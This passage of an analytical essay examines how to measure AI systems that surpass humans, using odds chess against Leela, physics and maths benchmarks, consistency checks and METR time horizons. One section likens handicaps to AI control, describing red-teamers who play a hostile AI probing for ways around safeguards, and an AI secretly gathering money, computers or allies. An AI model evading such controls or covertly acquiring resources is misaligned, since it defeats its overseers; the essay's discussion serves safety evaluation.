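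A single human win limits how far ahead the AI could plausibly be. If Lee's chance per game against AlphaGo had been below about 1%, he would have had less than a 5% chance of winning even one of their five games. By that 5% standard, his win in the fourth game rules out a gap above about 795 Elo points. The lower limit is very low, because by the same standard Lee could have been up to 113 points stronger than AlphaGo despite losing 4–1.

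In chess, draws make a losing streak somewhat more informative. When a weak player avoids losing, the result is usually a draw, which is worth half as much as a win, so a long run without a draw raises the minimum rating gap by up to 120 points. The assumption that the chance of winning stays the same matters more. After Wang and colleagues patched KataGo, their first adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games, which implies a gap of more than 1,000 points. Their next adversary won 97% of its games. The minimum gap was correct for the first adversary but did not apply to an opponent that played differently.

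### Getting the results back to even

Results are most informative when either side could win. If the weaker side's expected score is *p*, the standard error of the estimated gap after *n* games is roughly

174 / √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) Elo points,

again ignoring draws. A hundred games between equals measure the difference to within about 35 points. When the weaker side scores 1%, the same precision takes about 2,500 games, and at a gap of 1,600 points it takes about 250,000.

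A handicap avoids this by making the contest nearly even again. The two sides increase it until the weaker one scores about half, and each game then gives as much information as a game between equals. DeepMind did this when it had versions of AlphaGo give each other handicap stones.

Chess pieces make a coarser handicap scale than Go stones. The developers of Leela, the self-taught engine, created a graded series of starting positions to fill the large gap between missing a knight and missing a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts a knight at 3 points, a rook at 4.6, a pair of bishops at 7 and a queen at 9, and estimates that each point of missing material lowers the program's performance by roughly 70 Elo. The developers remove only pieces, not pawns, because removing pawns can open lines for the pieces behind them, which offsets part of the handicap. They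 also remove both bishops or neither, because a lone bishop controls squares of only one colour, which makes the game lopsided.

### An amateur tries it on Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal, a casual player with an estimated international rating of 1100, tried to find the handicap needed to break even against Stockfish 14. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating should win about one game in a million against Stockfish without a handicap.

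With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, and with two extra bishops the score was about even. With an extra rook, titotal lost about twenty games before getting a draw, and played another thirty before winning one. An extra knight didn't help at all.

The results for the rook and the two bishops look odd, because by the usual count a rook is worth five pawns and two bishops are worth six. titotal's explanation was that a rook starts in the corner and takes a long time to join the game. Until it does, the human is in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time it does, most of the lead is gone.

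An extra queen was enough because titotal could trade pieces. The human starts with 39 points of material against the engine's 30, which is 30% more. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the human has 27 points against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

titotal was answering a popular argument about superhuman AI, which compares humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster and concludes that the details of the fight don't matter. If an amateur can beat the best engine with a queen's head start, then a large enough advantage in resources can outweigh a huge advantage in skill, and humanity might have such an advantage if it caught a hostile AI early. titotal added that the experiment said very little about what would count as a queen in a real conflict.

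The essay also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who says that a handicap is worth less to weaker players. He estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an International Master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to an 1800-rated player, and 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. titotal's father, a strong player, used to beat titotal even when playing without a queen. So the break-even handicap can't be converted into Elo points at a fixed rate, and a measurement with one opponent doesn't directly carry over to another.

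### The Leela odds bots

Stockfish turned out to be the wrong engine for the experiment. Since 2024, Leela's developers have been running programs on Lichess that specialise in playing with missing pieces. Kaufman runs them on his home computers. He reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they had played more than a million games by December 2025.

Older engines did poorly against grandmasters at knight odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three such matches. An odds-trained version of Leela then played an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Komodo scored 33% and Leela 83%, a difference of about 400 Elo points if one ignores that they played different people.

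Slower games suit the human player. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight games against Leela Chess Zero, with an extra knight in each. He had an hour plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela answered almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). He led 4–3 before the last game and won the match narrowly (Blass and Kaufman, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025).

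In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, playing without a knight is not enough of a handicap to make Leela's games against top players close. Kaufman and Blass report that Leela scored 8.5 out of 9 against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, and 137.5 to 2.5 against opponents rated between 2600 and 2800 on Lichess. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025), published a few months later, reports that players from the world's top 50 scored 4% in 80 games, without a win. Results this lopsided are as hard to interpret as those of normal chess, and the solution is again to increase the handicap.

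Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a classical event held on 29 November 2025, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to twelve games at once on one graphics card. The players competed for prize money, which gave them a reason to try hard, and they met at a club, where they had little opportunity to cheat. In 31 games Leela started without a rook, against opponents with an average international rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

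That is a score of 71%, which corresponds to a rating of 2321, with a margin of error of about 110 points either way because there were only 31 games. If the humans had lost all 31, the result would have shown only that the gap was above about 400 points.

Kaufman puts the break-even point for a rook higher, at about 2400, because Leela did better against the stronger players. Its performance rating against titled players was 2417. Leela treats every opponent as strong enough to score half at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening has gone badly. Weaker players took these draws, while stronger ones played on. The field was also young, and young players tend to be better than their ratings.

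The table gives Kaufman's break-even estimates for long games and the bots' approximate performance level in blitz. The ratings are those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

| Leela plays without | Long games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | about 2600 | far above the world's top 50 |
| A rook | about 2400 | about 2900 |
| Two knights | about 2000 | no estimate |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | no estimate | about 2580 |
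| A queen | no estimate | close to an International Master |

Some of these figures are less solid than others. Only two of the games in Jerusalem were at knight odds. The two-knight figure is a guess that corrects the result of five games. Leela performed at only 1743 in those games, three of which were against 12- and 13-year-olds.

The queen-for-knight figure comes from a public challenge in March 2026, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match. Leela scored over 86% against the strong players in roughly the first 300 games, so he gave the humans an extra second per move. International Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32. Xiong's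 margin is small for 34 games, and a player who was only even with the bot could easily have done as well. Still, it took a super-grandmaster to roughly break even with a bot that started each game in a position any strong player would normally resign.

### Why the break-even point keeps moving

An ordinary engine chooses the move that turns out best if the opponent replies perfectly. This works well against everybody from an even position, but it hardly helps when the engine is a queen down, because every move then loses against perfect replies and the engine has little basis for choosing among them.

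Suppose the engine can choose between two moves. The first leads to a slow but certain loss. The second loses at once if the opponent finds the only good reply, but 60% of strong human players will miss it and lose most of their advantage. An engine that assumes perfect replies will play the first move, while one that can predict human mistakes will play the second.

Unfamiliar positions add to the problem, because engines learn from games in which both sides start with all their pieces. Leela Chess Zero reports that when its developers had the regular version of Leela play without bishops, the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the pawns that the bishops would have protected.

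The developers' first remedy was a setting called *contempt*, which makes the program choose moves as if its opponent will play weaker replies. With this setting alone, the queen-odds bot performed at about 1800 on Lichess's rating scale for medium-length games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

They then trained new networks on games between two unequal programs. One is a version of Leela that starts with pieces missing, and the other imitates human players, as Maia does. The programs never swap colours, so the network learns how to play from behind with one colour and how people play with the other. According to Kaufman, each network needs 100,000 to 500,000 such games. The number is that low because training starts from a finished Leela network.

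When a program searches deeper into a position, it also finds better replies for its opponent. Eventually the imagined opponent plays as well as the program itself, and no trap appears worth setting. In February 2025 the developers also introduced a method that keeps the forecast of human replies fixed during the search. Kaufman calls the gain in strength major.

The training supplied both knowledge of human weaknesses and practice at being behind, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, disputes that the bots work only against people. He argues that a side that is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, since being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. In his tests, the bots did about as well at odds against a 2500-rated person as against a human-like program of the same strength.

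Thinking time shifts the break-even point about as much as training does. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against top players but 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. Kaufman attributes the difference of about 600 points to the humans' thinking time.

titotal had a Lichess rating of about 1600 at medium speed, so a score of 90% means that Stockfish without a queen performed at about 1220. By late 2024 the developers put their queen-odds bot at 2000 to 2700, depending on the speed of the game. Even at the bottom of that range, a 1600-rated player should score only about 9% against it. The comparison is rough because Stockfish and the bot didn't play under the same conditions, but a difference of nearly 800 points leaves a lot of room for error. Stockfish is a strong engine, but it lost to titotal so often because it had never learned to play without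 a queen against people.

A break-even handicap therefore measures how well a particular program plays from behind, and gives only a lower bound on how much disadvantage intelligence can overcome. A better-trained program of about the same general strength may overcome much more. Kaufman expects the odds bots to keep improving much faster than engines do at normal chess.

titotal's more general claim survives. There is still a handicap at which almost anyone can win. Under Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess reported beating Leela after it started without both bishops and both knights. It took about ten attempts. With only a queen and two rooks left, the program had few ways to create trouble, and after some trades the reader could check every threat before moving.

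### Losing without feeling outclassed

In May 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, set out to play three games with an extra knight. He won the first and lost the next two, then decided to continue until he won again, but he didn't win another. Of the sixteen games he played, he lost thirteen, ten of them in a row, and drew two. Kaufman thought that an extra rook would make the match "pretty competitive".

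About eight weeks later Nakamura tried a rook handicap and lost 9.5–4.5, with two wins and five draws. Kaufman writes that the score surprised Nakamura, who had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. A faster graphics card may partly explain the result, though Kaufman thinks it helped only modestly.

Nakamura knew that he was the weaker side and had just lost a match to nearly the same program, but he still overestimated how much a rook handicap would help him. Kaufman, who had seen more of these games than anyone, had apparently overestimated it too. Both matches were short, but together they suggest that getting a rook handicap instead of a knight was worth about 200 Elo points to Nakamura, which is also the difference between Kaufman's later estimates for long games. Kaufman now thinks that a rook is worth only about one pawn more than a knight at the start of a game,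 and he says the traditional values apply to endgames. titotal had encountered the same problem two years earlier.

Less famous players often don't feel outclassed at all. Gillen writes that playing Leela "feels like playing chess while tired", with one blunder after another, and that the occasional win doesn't seem to have been difficult. In a 2025 forum comment that the *‘AI chess’ directory* credits to Järviniemi, a player rated about 2100 in fast games described losing ten games in a row to silly mistakes and constantly feeling just one mistake away from winning. The player compared this to the near wins that keep people gambling in casinos.

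This impression is partly true. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) says that people lose partly through blunders and partly because Leela outplays them, and that a loss at full queen odds usually requires a fairly obvious blunder. But blunders are much more common in difficult positions, and Leela keeps creating them. In the 2026 challenge, beating it took more than 70 moves on average. If a player under this pressure has a 3% chance of making a decisive mistake on each move, the mistake looks like bad luck on any one move, but the chance of making at least one in 70 moves is 88%.

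The games from Jerusalem show how precisely people had to play to win. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Everyone who won with an extra rook scored at least 97%, and some people lost despite scoring above 90%.

A player who blames every defeat on a careless moment will expect to win the next game by being more careful. Players could correct this mistake by treating the score as evidence about the opponent, but they can see how often they lose and still be wrong about why.

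Gillen also warns that the online results probably make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who lose keep going, as Nakamura did. Leela moves fast, which tempts people to play fast too. A reader added that people may resign early when a rematch is always available. In one of Gillen's graphs, a single user with more than a thousand games distorts the result for a whole rating band. The tournament in Jerusalem avoided most of these problems because the players couldn't choose when to stop.

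### Handicaps outside games

Some advantages outside games can serve as handicaps, as removing a rook does in chess, and the simplest is extra time. A team of security experts could get a week for a task that an AI has to finish in an hour, and the organisers could vary the two limits until both sides did equally well. They could do the same with computing power, access to tools, information about the task or the number of people on the team. The organisers can adjust these handicaps in small steps and repeat the contest as often as they need, because losing harms nobody.

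Gillen compares odds chess with *AI control*, the attempt to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. He quotes a proposal in which human testers play the part of a hostile AI and look for ways around the safeguards. The proposal relies on the real AI having disadvantages the testers don't, such as less time to think in private, less information about the safeguards and no chance to practise. Developers can set the size of each disadvantage, and could test how large they need to be before the attacks stop working.

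As the odds bots show, such a test could go wrong if the attacker has never practised under the restrictions. We may then learn as little from its failure as from Stockfish's losses to titotal. The proposal calls for testers who are at least as good at finding attacks as the AI would be. They should also be at least as good at working under the particular handicap, and a restriction that held last year needs testing again once attackers have had time to train against it.

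Armies, power stations and factories are much less suitable as a handicap, even though they are what people usually mean when they say that humanity starts with more pieces. Nobody can fight a war repeatedly, with a little less each time, to find where the chances are even. Humanity's advantage can also shrink without anyone noticing, because an AI might acquire money, computers or human allies in secret. A chess engine that starts without its queen can only get one back by promoting a pawn, which its opponent would see.

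People also have to be able to use their advantages. An extra knight in chess is worth little to an eight-year-old, and a large army is worth little to a government that can't agree on whether to act. Simulated conflicts can be repeated, but the people who write the rules can only include moves they have thought of.

Misjudging a handicap can be worse than misjudging an opponent on equal terms. Suppose humans with the equivalent of an extra queen have won nine of ten practice rounds against a powerful AI that never trained for such a position, so they put their chance of winning at 0.90. The AI they actually face has trained for it and puts its own chance at 0.91. The two estimates add up to 1.81, far above the threshold of 1.2 in the earlier bargaining examples, and each side has a record of results that supports its estimate.

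## Can people measure today's AI systems where these surpass them?

Outside games, people usually measure an AI by giving it tasks and grading its answers, either themselves or with an answer key that a person wrote. If judging an answer takes about as much skill as finding it, this method should stop working once the AI is better than the person who grades the answers or wrote the key. But in some kinds of work, checking an answer takes far less skill than finding one, so people can grade an AI that is much better than they are at finding answers.

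### Answers that are easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939. It concerns maps that move every point of a space using formulas built only from addition and multiplication. At each point, a number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches the space nearby. If that number is never zero, points that start close enough together always end up in different places. The conjecture held that if the number is also the same everywhere, no two points end up in the same place, however far apart they start.

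On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. He had found it with Claude Fable, one of the company's models. Anyone can check the map by computing the determinant and looking for two points that it sends to the same place, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for this check. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that independent verifications appeared the same day the map was announced. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the example extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

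The counterexample is good evidence that mathematicians were outdone, since they had looked for a proof or a counterexample for decades. It isn't clear exactly who outdid them, because Alpöge chose the problem and, as Ramos and colleagues record, another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question. The counterexample is much weaker evidence of how far they were outdone. A model that could barely solve this problem would have produced the same map as one that could solve a hundred like it, and outsiders don't know how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

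The map shows almost nothing about how the AI found it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. They could account for which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not for their coefficients.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is much harder to read. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Someone reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers who want to be sure of the result have to trust the small program that checks the steps and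 confirm that the formal statement at the end means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to follow the argument.

Lean has become the usual way to settle such matters. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), it also played a major role in work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI solved in September.

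Like the counterexample, the Riemann proof sets a lower bound on the AI's strength but no upper bound, and its lower bound is higher. It gives better evidence about the AI's methods, because the whole argument is written out and people can study it for as long as they like. A version of only 76,000 lines followed within five days. But mathematicians can study it this way only because the proof is finished and nobody is waiting for their reply. In a conflict, a weaker side that learned the stronger side's method from a completed example would learn it too late. Most plans in a conflict also can't be checked in advance, since no calculation shows whether a negotiating strategy will work.

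### When the answer key is wrong

Ordinary test questions have an answer that somebody already knows. Once an AI is better than the people who wrote the answers, some of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the answer key.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts across theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and most physicists could attempt only a fraction of the problems. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess and that a computer can compare with the key. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 out of 50.

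Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked it wrong on several more problems. They then went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems. The physicists found a subtle error in their own solution to each one, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

Astra's answers helped the experts find their own mistakes, because each disagreement showed them which calculation to redo. The experts could still redo those calculations, so they could judge a model that calculates better than they do. If an expert and the model had made the same error, it would have gone unnoticed, because nobody had a reason to recheck a problem on which they agreed.

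The same thing has happened on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six well-known physics tests. Only 19 were mistakes by the model. In 194 cases the question or its official answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grading program had marked a correct answer wrong. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had (√6/18)P, which is equal. On CritPt, a test of research-level problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% before the audit and 88% after it, though the second figure covers only the 54 of 70 problems that the physicists had checked and kept.

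These corrections may overshoot a little. On four of the six tests, the reviewers looked only at questions where the original grader had rejected all of the model's answers, so they could not find wrong answers marked correct because of an error in the answer key.

An answer key with errors can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. If the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90, while a model that has learned to give the experts' answers, mistakes included, scores 100. The professionals who marked AlphaGo down for its soft moves were in effect using such a key.

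Physics also has tasks without known answers, and the models look weaker on them. Ansari and colleagues gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them. Chandra and colleagues found that agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. They admit that this is an impression from experience and conversation, and it also depends on human judgment of what is dull.

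### Catching contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find errors when nobody knows the right answer. An observer asks the AI two questions whose answers have to fit together in a known way. If the answers don't fit, at least one is wrong.

Suppose White is in check and has only one legal move. An engine estimates White's chance of winning at 70% before the move and 40% after it. White had no choice, so the true chance must be the same before and after the move. A beginner who has no idea who is winning can therefore prove that at least one of the engine's estimates was off by 15 percentage points or more.

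Other checks flip the board left to right when neither side can castle, or compare a position before and after the engine's own recommended move. The engine's evaluation should stay the same in both cases. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in the evaluations of Leela, which is far stronger than any human. They also found contradictions in GPT-4's forecasts, which predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse. An AI judge they tested granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to his record.

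Contradictions are useful here because they put an upper limit on an AI's accuracy, which a string of correct answers can't do. The limit applies only to accuracy on those questions, not to strength against people. Leela sometimes gives contradictory answers and still beats every human player. Consistency also doesn't show that a program has any knowledge of chess, since one that answers 50% to every question about every position is perfectly consistent.

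*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) scores contradictions in a model's forecasts by how much money a bettor could make from them. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, then by its own forecasts a ticket that pays a dollar if a given party wins is worth 60 cents. A bettor who sells it one ticket on each party collects $1.20, pays out at most a dollar, and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins. The researchers found that models with fewer such contradictions tended to make more accurate forecasts. People could therefore get some idea of which forecaster is better before any of the events happen.

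That correlation might not hold if developers trained their models to pass the checks, because it is easier to make forecasts agree with one another than to make them accurate.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

The most widely quoted measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

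METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. (METR also estimates how steep the curve is, which this version leaves out.) This is the Elo formula with tasks in place of opponents, and a task that takes people ten times as long counts as an opponent 400 points stronger.

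A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. The model usually finishes much faster. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and the tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours.

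The steps on this scale are also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human times, which often come from few attempts. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are thus more reliable for measuring how fast models are improving than for measuring how good any one model is.

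The bigger difficulty arises when models pass every task. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a collection take people 16 hours each, and a model completes all ten. By the 5% standard used earlier for losing streaks, and with the formula above, its horizon is at least 46 hours. A model with a horizon of 1,600 hours would get a perfect score about 90% of the time, and one with a horizon of 16,000 hours about 99% of the time. The test can't tell those two apart, and as a later section shows, no test of this kind can put an upper bound on a model's horizon.

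By February 2026, METR had almost run out of software tasks hard enough to measure Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because few tasks were left that could show where the model would fail. The difficulty of the long tasks was also uncertain, since METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

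METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because timing several people on dozens of tasks that each take a skilled person a week requires years of work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models may outgrow the tasks before the collection is ready.

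Much of what researchers do has no answer that a computer can check. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that METR now rates the newest models as borderline above its bar for this work, whereas a year earlier models were clearly below it. This measurement depends on METR's staff being better than the models at designing tests. If a model overtook them, they would be grading work better than their own, as Kruger and Dunning's weaker students did.

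### Tests and real work

Even a correct horizon may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal tasks. Its projected horizon for 1 September is 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

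Naam concludes that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. The gap is so large that some of his conclusion probably holds, but an 80% success rate is an awkward standard for real work. He discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of employees' requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length, and every model's horizon would be zero, however capable it was. METR removes most such tasks from its tests by making sure the instructions are complete, but this also removes much of what makes real work difficult.

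Estimates of AI progress can remain uncertain even when evaluators look inside a company. In October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's summary of the results, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to read it.

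Readers of the assessment know even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help its competitors. Go players in February 2016 lacked the same kind of information about AlphaGo, and they had no one inside DeepMind to tell them that the information existed.

### Strong at hard things, weak at easy ones

AI systems often fail at easy tasks even when they can do harder ones in the same field. People expect ability to work as it does in chess, where a player who can find a ten-move combination can also see that a queen is under attack.

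Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one AI model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of them correctly on a single try, but the average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. The mistakes had a pattern, since almost three quarters of them came from misreading images, and more time to reason helped far less with those than with text. Occasional random slips could still explain the size of the drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would be right five times in a row 86% of the time.

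Ability is uneven within a single field too. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than succeeding about half the time on each, as one might expect from its time horizon. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

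An observer who sees only a few of a model's answers can therefore underestimate or overestimate it. They may decide it is stupid after watching it misread a picture of a clock, or trust it with any task after reading about the Riemann hypothesis.

Economists have measured how people use one answer to predict another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed participants how someone had answered one question and asked how they now expected that person to do on another. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. The judgements followed regular patterns, but the models' abilities did not match them. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few impressive answers had made people too confident.

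Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for an AI. They think much less of an AI when it fails at something humans find easy, and much more of it when it succeeds at something humans find difficult. Neither result necessarily indicates much about the AI's other abilities.

Go professionals misjudged AlphaGo's strength at one game, where strength is roughly a single number, but there may be no such number for a general AI. An estimate of its strength in a conflict would depend on which abilities the conflict required. A negotiator who has seen the AI make silly mistakes could overestimate humanity's chances, and would have plenty of real examples to support that view.

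### Have forecasts improved since Seoul?

In 2016, experts predicted the result of a match without allowing for how quickly the program was improving. Forecasters have since had many more chances to learn to allow for this, and mathematics offers some of the clearest tests of whether they have.

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score an AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they predicted 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025.

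In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. The experts' forecast was poor but closer than the superforecasters', whereas in 2016 general forecasters did better than Go players.

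| Forecast made | By | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Professional forecasters | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| 2022 | AI experts | Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| January 2026 | Cotra | Longest time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours in November, on new tasks |

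The last forecast in the table, by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, looks excellent. Unlike the Go professionals, Cotra extended the past trend to the end of the year, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raised this to 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. But seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

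Nobody can say which of her two forecasts was better, because the measure changed before the year was over. METR measured the 27 hours on harder tasks than those she had in mind, and only for public models. When she revised her forecast, she warned that METR might not be able to build tasks long enough to test it. If the November figure is comparable nonetheless, her first forecast was nearly right and her revised one was too high by a factor of about four, which would resemble the swing in opinion after Lee Sedol's second defeat.

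Late in 2026 several prominent forecasters publicly brought forward their dates for advanced AI. The AI Futures Project reported in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November that all the update's contributors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the contributor who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

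Together, these revisions are weaker evidence than they look. Much of the optimism about AI's progress, like the pessimism about AlphaGo in 2016, may come from a few sources. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment of Anthropic moved many people towards shorter timelines, and the AI Futures Project's main evidence was also an estimate of how much AI was speeding up one lab's research. Patel was most impressed by the results in mathematics, the field where answers are easiest to check.

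Experts also still disagree widely. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in spring 2026, the median expert did not expect AI to beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2050. That milestone is broader than the others, and the poll came before the summer's results. In a debate in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as his median for full automation.

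Forecasters have improved in that they now consider the rate of progress, not just the latest system, and openly admit when they have been wrong. But most of their forecasts of specific results in mathematics were still too low, and it is too early to score the bolder forecasts they have made since.

### Using one AI to measure another

Go commentators now run a program such as KataGo during a game, and it estimates each player's chance of winning after every move. The commentators in Seoul had nothing as good and had to rely on their own reading of the position. People could likewise use AI systems to judge answers they can't judge themselves.

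People already do this to some extent. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, most of the grading mistakes came from two tests whose graders followed fixed rules. On a test that also used a language model as a judge, the grader was at fault in only 3 of 22 cases, presumably because a language model can recognise the same formula in a different form. Chandra and colleagues still avoided AI judges, which they considered an extra source of error. Comparing an answer with a known solution is also an easy kind of judging. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people.

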